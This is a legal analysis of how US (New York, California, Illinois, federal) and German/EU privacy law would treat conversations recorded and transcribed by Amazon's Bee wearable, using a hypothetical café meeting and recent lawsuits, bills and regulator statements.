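The ruling left open whether Otter broke the law. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the tool defence failed at this stage because the plaintiffs plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them to develop its own machine-learning models. A Bee plaintiff would have trouble making that allegation about text that Amazon can't decrypt. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) suggests that the plaintiffs' theories could apply to other consumer products that train AI on user data. It therefore matters a good deal whether Amazon will promise not to train AI on data from the Frontier and the Eclipse.

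The July 2026 suit against Granola also involves a product that people may not notice is capturing their speech, as can happen with Bee. Some notetakers join a meeting as a visible participant, but Granola takes the audio directly from the user's computer, so other people see nothing. The complaint alleges that the company deliberately designed its product to work without telling everyone on the call. Amazon could answer a similar complaint by pointing to Bee's light and permission prompt. Evidence on whether people notice such lights would then be important in court.

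### The federal claim

Federal law is harder for Sam to use because Nora's consent is normally enough to make the recording legal, and her consent can protect Amazon as well as her. The Otter plaintiffs tried to get around this by invoking the exception for recordings made for a criminal or tortious purpose. According to the law firm MoFo, they accuse Otter of intruding on their privacy and, in effect, of taking their conversations to train its products for profit. The exception seems to require a purpose separate from the recording itself, and training at least meets that requirement.

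The equivalent argument against Amazon would be that it intercepted Sam's words in order to sell things to Nora. That argument seems weaker, because a court would have to find that suggesting a novel is a tort, and most people would struggle to describe the harm.

The strangers don't have to overcome one-party consent, but they would face the same questions about privacy and intent as in a claim against Nora.

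Companies can avoid liability under the federal law in other ways. In January 2026, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a claim against RingCentral, which provides a business phone platform, and a dental company that used it. The judge accepted that the plaintiff had alleged a real privacy injury, but applied an exception for interceptions in the ordinary course of business. Amazon might not qualify for that exception, because it only listens to phone calls and doesn't carry them as RingCentral does.

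### Voiceprints in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, could make Amazon liable for measuring Sam's voice even if it doesn't keep what he says. Before collecting a voiceprint, a company has to tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get a written release. It also has to publish a schedule for destroying the data. The Walkers accused Otter of breaking these rules. Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection* (2025) reports that they alleged Otter had no written consent, and Law360's *Pierson Walker et al v. Otter.ai, Inc* (2025) reports that they also alleged it had no published retention policy.

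A spoken "sure" would protect Nora under most recording laws but wouldn't satisfy the Illinois law. Illinois has accepted electronic signatures since 2024, so Sam could sign on a phone, but Bee's permission prompt doesn't appear to give him anything to sign.

The act sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual damages if they are higher, plus legal fees. The person suing doesn't have to prove any harm beyond the violation. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one award from a company that repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. If the owner of one $74.99 Frontier in Chicago talks to 200 people in a year, and Bee negligently makes a voiceprint of each, Amazon could still owe $200,000.

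Amazon's liability here depends on whether Bee makes such voiceprints, and the public evidence doesn't settle that. Goodwin's *AI Transcription Tools Under Scrutiny* explains that software may create a voiceprint when it measures characteristics such as pitch and uses them to identify someone. Software can transcribe words without doing this, but it usually has to measure voices to tell speakers apart, and Bee's developer feed labels speakers.

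A label such as "speaker_1" doesn't name anyone. If Bee compares voices only within one conversation and then discards the measurements, Amazon could argue that it has told Sam and Nora apart without identifying either of them. That argument is much weaker if Bee recognises Sam's voice the next time they meet. The voice patterns that BGR found mentioned in Bee's 2025 notice could be the owner's alone. But to determine that Sam isn't Nora, the software presumably has to measure his voice too, at least briefly, and the act covers capturing a voiceprint as well as storing one.

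Amazon could also argue that Nora controls Bee's data through her key. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court held that Apple didn't possess or collect the fingerprints and face scans that customers used to unlock their phones, because the data stayed on the customers' own devices and under their control. But Nora's data is on Amazon's servers, and the people in the Apple case had chosen to scan themselves, while Sam made no such choice.

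### Why Nora can't accept the terms for Sam

Amazon tells customers in its Privacy Notice that "by using Amazon Services, you are consenting to the practices described". Someone who talks to a person wearing a Bee isn't using it. A contract generally binds only the people who agree to it, and the wearer can't agree on a friend's behalf unless the friend has given them that authority.

This can leave Sam in a stronger position than Nora in a dispute with Amazon. The notice subjects her privacy claims to the limits on damages, the dispute rules, and Washington State law. Sam can sue where he lives, under his own state's law, and on behalf of other bystanders.

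Sam probably shops on Amazon, though, and the company could argue that he accepted the same notice when he bought something there, and that it covers "any dispute over privacy" with Amazon. He could reply that accepting terms for his own shopping doesn't mean he agreed to let a friend's wristband transcribe him. That reply seems stronger on the question of consent than on where and how he may sue.

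Amazon's terms could also require Nora to get everyone's permission. This would let Amazon blame her, and might help it argue that it never intended an illegal recording, but it wouldn't turn Sam's silence into consent. Goodwin advises organisations that use these tools to get explicit consent from everyone before recording, and says that in all-party states the platform or workflow has to enforce this. Bee's prompt only reminds the user. Sam's consent is more likely to cover Amazon if Nora mentions the company when she asks him.

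### SB 690 and the vetoed wearables bill

California considered two bills in 2026 that could have changed Amazon's position, but neither did. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one of them, SB 690, on 30 September. Under it, only the state attorney general can now bring claims over websites and apps under Section 638.51, a different part of the state's privacy law. That section bans devices that record the routing details of a communication, such as the numbers someone dials. Law firms had used it to sue over ordinary website tracking, and the number of such suits grew from about 600 to nearly 4,000 after the bill was introduced in 2025, according to the Office of Senator Caballero, who wrote the bill.

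The bill takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not affect claims under Sections 631 and 632, according to the law firm Venable (2026), so Sam could still seek $5,000 per violation from Amazon. An earlier draft would have exempted anything done for a "commercial business purpose" from both sections (CalMatters, 2026), and Amazon could have argued that the exemption covered its processing of Bee conversations.

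Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026) report in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* that Newsom asked legislators to revisit other parts of the law. They think he meant the wiretap section, and they say plaintiffs' lawyers are already moving their claims to Section 631, though its requirements are harder to meet.

On the same day, Newsom vetoed SB 1130, the wearables bill that would also have banned products for defeating recording lights. It had passed the Assembly 57–14 and the Senate 29–10. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026), wearers would have needed explicit consent to record people in any part of a shop or office where those people could reasonably expect privacy. From 2028, every wearable recorder sold in California would have needed a signal prominent enough to alert a reasonable person nearby, which might have forced Amazon to redesign the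 Frontier's light.

The bill would have helped Sam less with a claim against Amazon. Makers and service providers would not have been liable for a wearer's illegal recording solely because they supplied the device or the software, and individuals would have had no right to sue under the bill's consent rule. The bill defined "capture" as storing sound or transmitting it to another person, and excluded temporary processing, so Amazon could have argued that a recorder that deletes its audio doesn't capture anything.

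## How would European law treat the same recording?

Germany would probably treat Nora's recording of Sam more strictly than New York does, and in some ways more strictly than California. European Union law could also give Sam rights over the text Nora keeps. For now this mainly concerns travellers, because Amazon doesn't appear to sell the recorders in Europe. On a help page that predates the Frontier, Bee says it ships only to US customers. Three days after the October launch, Retail-News' *Amazon stellt zwei neue KI-Geräte von Bee vor* (2026) reported that Amazon had introduced the new devices in the US and that a European launch was still unclear.

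The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), can apply to a company outside the EU that offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there. It may not apply to Amazon if Nora takes her Frontier on holiday to Berlin. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, has said the GDPR doesn't cover a company's collection of data from an American tourist who uses its news app in the EU, if the app is aimed only at the US market. Sam might have a better argument that the GDPR applies if he lives in Berlin, because Bee may store facts about him, though a single conversation is a weak example of monitoring.

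German criminal law applies to anyone who records in Germany, including tourists. If Amazon launches Bee in Europe, it will also have to follow the GDPR.

### Does the household exemption cover Nora?

The GDPR doesn't apply to a private person's "purely personal or household activity". If that describes Nora's notes, she doesn't need a legal basis under the GDPR to keep them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowly interpreted the same exemption in the GDPR's predecessor in *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014).

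Ryneš had fixed a camera under the eaves of his house after unknown people repeatedly attacked his family and broke his windows. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. When someone broke another window with a catapult, the footage made it possible to identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the camera's legality. The Czech regulator found that Ryneš had broken the law by filming people in the street without informing them or getting their consent. The CJEU held that the exemption covered only purely personal activity, so it didn't apply to a camera that filmed even part of a public space.

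The judgment also gives Nora an argument, because letters and address books stay within the exemption even if they touch on other people's private lives. She could compare her notes on Sam to a diary. That seems convincing for a conversation at her kitchen table, but less so in a café, where the microphones may also pick up the strangers. She could reply that Ryneš deliberately pointed his camera at the street, while she only wanted to record Sam. But his camera covered one stretch of footpath, and someone who wears a Frontier all day takes it into shops, trains and waiting rooms.

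Using the transcript as a memory aid wouldn't be enough to qualify for the exemption. In 2018, the CJEU held that the exemption didn't cover notes Jehovah's Witnesses took about people they visited, even though the notes served as a memory aid for later visits. Preaching to strangers is less private than coffee with a friend, so the case doesn't settle whether the exemption covers Nora. All-day recording in public probably falls outside the exemption, and recording for work almost certainly does.

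Krempl (2026) reports in *Smart Glasses and the GDPR* that, according to Hamburg's data protection regulator, wearers of Meta's camera glasses lose the exemption if they film uninvolved people or let Meta use the material to train AI. By the same logic, Nora's position would be weaker if she let Amazon's shop use what Bee picks up.

### Who would be responsible for Sam's words?

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. If the exemption doesn't apply, Nora is a controller, because she chose to record Sam and keep the text. PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* describes a September 2026 report in which the regulator similarly held both wearers and Meta responsible for getting bystanders' permission.

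Amazon couldn't rely on Nora's exemption because, under the GDPR's introductory text, the law still applies to companies that provide the means for personal or household processing. Amazon would probably argue that it is only a processor, meaning a company that handles data on a controller's instructions. That argument resembles the "tool" argument in California and has the same weakness once the shopping connection is on.

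Even if encryption prevents Amazon's employees from opening transcripts, a regulator could treat the company as a joint controller because it decides how Bee summarises conversations and what kinds of facts Bee stores. In the Jehovah's Witnesses case, the CJEU said that an organisation can be jointly responsible for data it has no access to. Dr. Datenschutz's *EDSA-Stellungnahme* interprets the EDPB's recent statement on smart glasses to mean that manufacturers and AI providers can be responsible too.

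Amazon has its European headquarters in Luxembourg, so that country's regulator, the CNPD, would probably lead any investigation. In 2021 it fined Amazon €746 million over advertising, and Amazon appealed. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

### On what basis could anyone keep the text?

A controller needs a legal basis to use someone's personal data. Nora would most likely rely on consent or on "legitimate interests", which requires weighing her reasons against the other person's rights.

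Consent has to be active. The German data protection association GDD explains in *Gesprächstranskription* (2026) that silence and preset options aren't enough, and that people must know the purpose, storage period and possible recipients. Germany's regulators took the same position on recorded phone calls in 2018, according to the telecoms trade association VATM. Its *KI-Anwendungen im Zusammenhang mit Telekommunikationsdienstleistungen für Geschäftskunden* (2024) says that callers can validly consent by saying "yes" or pressing a key, but not by staying on the line after an announcement. An announcement that would protect Nora in Washington State would therefore not be enough under this standard.

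Legitimate interests can justify a recording only if it is necessary. GDD says a transcript isn't necessary if handwritten notes would be enough. In its guide for companies, *KI-gestützte Transkription von Videokonferenzen* (2026), it adds that convenience and efficiency aren't sufficient reasons, but that including people with hearing loss can be. One customer quoted on Bee's *Your personal wearable AI* page is hearing impaired and calls the device one of the most helpful tools in daily life. That customer would have a much stronger case than Nora, who could write down the title of a novel.

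Lawyers disagree about how often this basis works for meetings. The law firm Brandi infers from a 2022 report by Saxony's regulator that participants must consent to transcription. The law firm SKW Schwarz thinks a company can sometimes do without consent if it limits the purpose, tells people in advance and gives them a real option not to take part. Nora could meet these conditions for Sam, but she hasn't met any of them for the strangers.

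Their conversation also concerns test results. The GDPR gives health data extra protection, so Nora would need an exception, such as explicit consent, in addition to legitimate interests. She might argue that the strangers had made the information public themselves, but that argument would be weak because they were talking quietly in a café.

Voiceprints raise a similar problem, because using someone's voice to identify them generally requires explicit consent. GDD advises companies to tell speakers apart by microphone channel or user account instead. This works on a video call, where each person has a separate connection, but not in a café, where Nora and Sam share the Frontier's two microphones.

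Bee's deletion of audio fits the German advice well. GDD recommends deleting the audio once the transcript exists, although it would accept a delay of about 72 hours so that a few authorised people could check disputed passages.

If the GDPR covers Nora, Sam can ask her for a copy of his data. He can also withdraw his consent, and she would then normally have to delete the data. If the household exemption protects her, he can only turn to Amazon. But the GDPR relaxes these duties when a controller can't identify the person asking, and Bee's encryption may prevent Amazon from identifying Sam.

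### Section 201 of the German Criminal Code

Section 201 makes it a crime to record another person's non-public speech on a sound carrier without authorisation. The maximum penalty is three years in prison, and attempts are also punishable. The section makes no exception for people taking part in the conversation, so Nora's own consent wouldn't be enough.

Whether speech is "non-public" depends partly on who can readily hear it. A Bavarian court, in a ruling published by Gesetze Bayern (2024), defined it as speech that isn't aimed at the general public and that people outside a defined circle can't readily hear. The court acquitted a woman who had recorded officials, because others could readily hear them. The strangers' talk might therefore be public in this sense if everyone nearby could follow it, but not if they had lowered their voices. The same test applies to Sam.

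It is less clear whether software that keeps only text makes a recording. GDD thinks it usually does, because most tools briefly store the audio before converting it. The law firm Heuking (2026) agrees. Schmidt, in *AI Transcription of Meetings*, disagrees about software that holds sound only in temporary memory and never saves a file. He says section 201 generally doesn't apply without a recording on a sound carrier.

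Schmidt's reading fits the wording of the statute better, since memory that loses its contents within seconds is an unusual sound carrier, but GDD's better serves the statute's purpose, because someone else obtains Sam's words either way. Amazon's claim that audio is "never stored" would help Nora under Schmidt's reading, but relying on it would be risky because Bee hasn't explained how it buffers sound. Schmidt also recommends processing speech on the user's device and switching off speaker recognition, partly to satisfy the GDPR, whereas Bee sends audio to a server and labels speakers.

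Section 201 separately bans using a listening device to intercept non-public speech that isn't meant for the user. Sam's words are meant for Nora, so this ban matters more for the strangers, or for the couple whose kitchen she leaves the Frontier in. A prosecutor would still have to prove that she intended to listen in.

Criminal law has a looser standard for consent than the GDPR. If Nora clearly tells Sam about the transcript and he keeps talking, GDD considers this implied consent, which is enough to avoid a crime. The GDPR would still require his active agreement, unless the household exemption applied or Nora had another legal basis.

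### Cayla and the ban on disguised listening devices

Germany also bans making, selling, importing or owning a transmitting device that looks like something else or is hidden in an everyday object, if it is particularly suited to and intended for listening to people unnoticed.

In February 2017, the Federal Network Agency applied an earlier version of this rule to My Friend Cayla, a talking doll with a microphone that sent children's questions over the internet to get answers. Its Bluetooth connection was so poorly secured that someone nearby could have listened through the doll. The agency removed Cayla from sale and told parents to destroy any doll they owned, but didn't plan to take action against the parents.

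The Frontier looks about as much like a fitness band as Cayla looked like an ordinary doll. But Amazon has a better defence than Cayla's maker had, because it sells the Frontier openly as a device that summarises conversations, and the band has an indicator light. Shops in Germany sell Meta's glasses, which also have a recording light, so a connected microphone in an everyday object isn't automatically illegal. The ban would be a greater risk if most people mistook the Frontier's light for a heart rate sensor. An early Pioneer that showed no light while recording would be harder to defend. The ban also covers importing and owning such devices, so a tourist would have reason to leave one at home.

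### What regulators have said about smart glasses

European regulators have recently written more about camera glasses than about audio recorders, but some of their concerns apply directly to Bee. Two days before Amazon's launch, the EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) warned that advanced microphones can record background conversations that don't involve the wearer. Strangers near someone wearing a Bee are in the same position. The statement also warned that people may change their behaviour because they might be recorded, even if they recognise the glasses.

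Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign when filming* reports that the EDPB wants the glasses to alert people nearby with bright lights, sounds or voice cues. Hamburg's regulator found that the light on Meta's glasses was often too dim to notice. Krempl reports that the regulator also saw hardly any legal basis for everyday use in public unless Meta improved the glasses' design and default settings. Amazon would probably face similar questions about the Frontier's light.

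National regulators are also telling wearers what the law requires. In a leaflet, Poland's regulator, UODO, reminds them that the GDPR covers any use beyond purely personal or household purposes. The leaflet cites a French survey from January 2026 in which 67% of respondents considered smart glasses a threat to privacy. Guidance from Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, announced in its *Thematic dossier* (2026), covers the possible duties of manufacturers, suppliers and professional users. Since the CNPD would probably supervise Amazon, this guidance may be the best early sign of how it would approach a European launch.

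Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage to Train AI* that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain want a common EU position on the glasses. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, agreed that safeguards are needed but said she was confident in the existing rules. Member states support changing the GDPR to state explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train AI, without giving people an unconditional right to object. The change could make it easier for Amazon to train AI on any Bee data it can read, but it wouldn't authorise Nora to record anyone.

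### The same coffee in Berlin

The table compares how the law in the three places treats the café conversation. The German column covers criminal law and the GDPR, assuming that the household exemption doesn't apply to Nora.

| What happens | New York | California | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora records Sam without telling him | Legal | Illegal if the conversation is confidential | Possibly a crime if it is non-public; probably breaches the GDPR |
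| She tells him and he keeps talking | Legal | Strong defence | Probably no crime, but not valid GDPR consent |
| She explains fully and he says yes | Legal | Legal | Legal, but a voiceprint needs explicit consent |
| The device captures the strangers | Depends mainly on whether she counts as "not present" | Depends on confidentiality and her intent | Depends on how easily others can hear and on her intent; no obvious GDPR basis |

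The GDPR applies throughout the EU, but each country has its own criminal law on recording, so the German column doesn't describe all of Europe. In the Netherlands, for example, people can generally record conversations they take part in without committing a crime. Dutch criminal law would therefore treat Nora's secret recording of Sam much as New York's does, but the GDPR could still restrict what she and Amazon do with the text.
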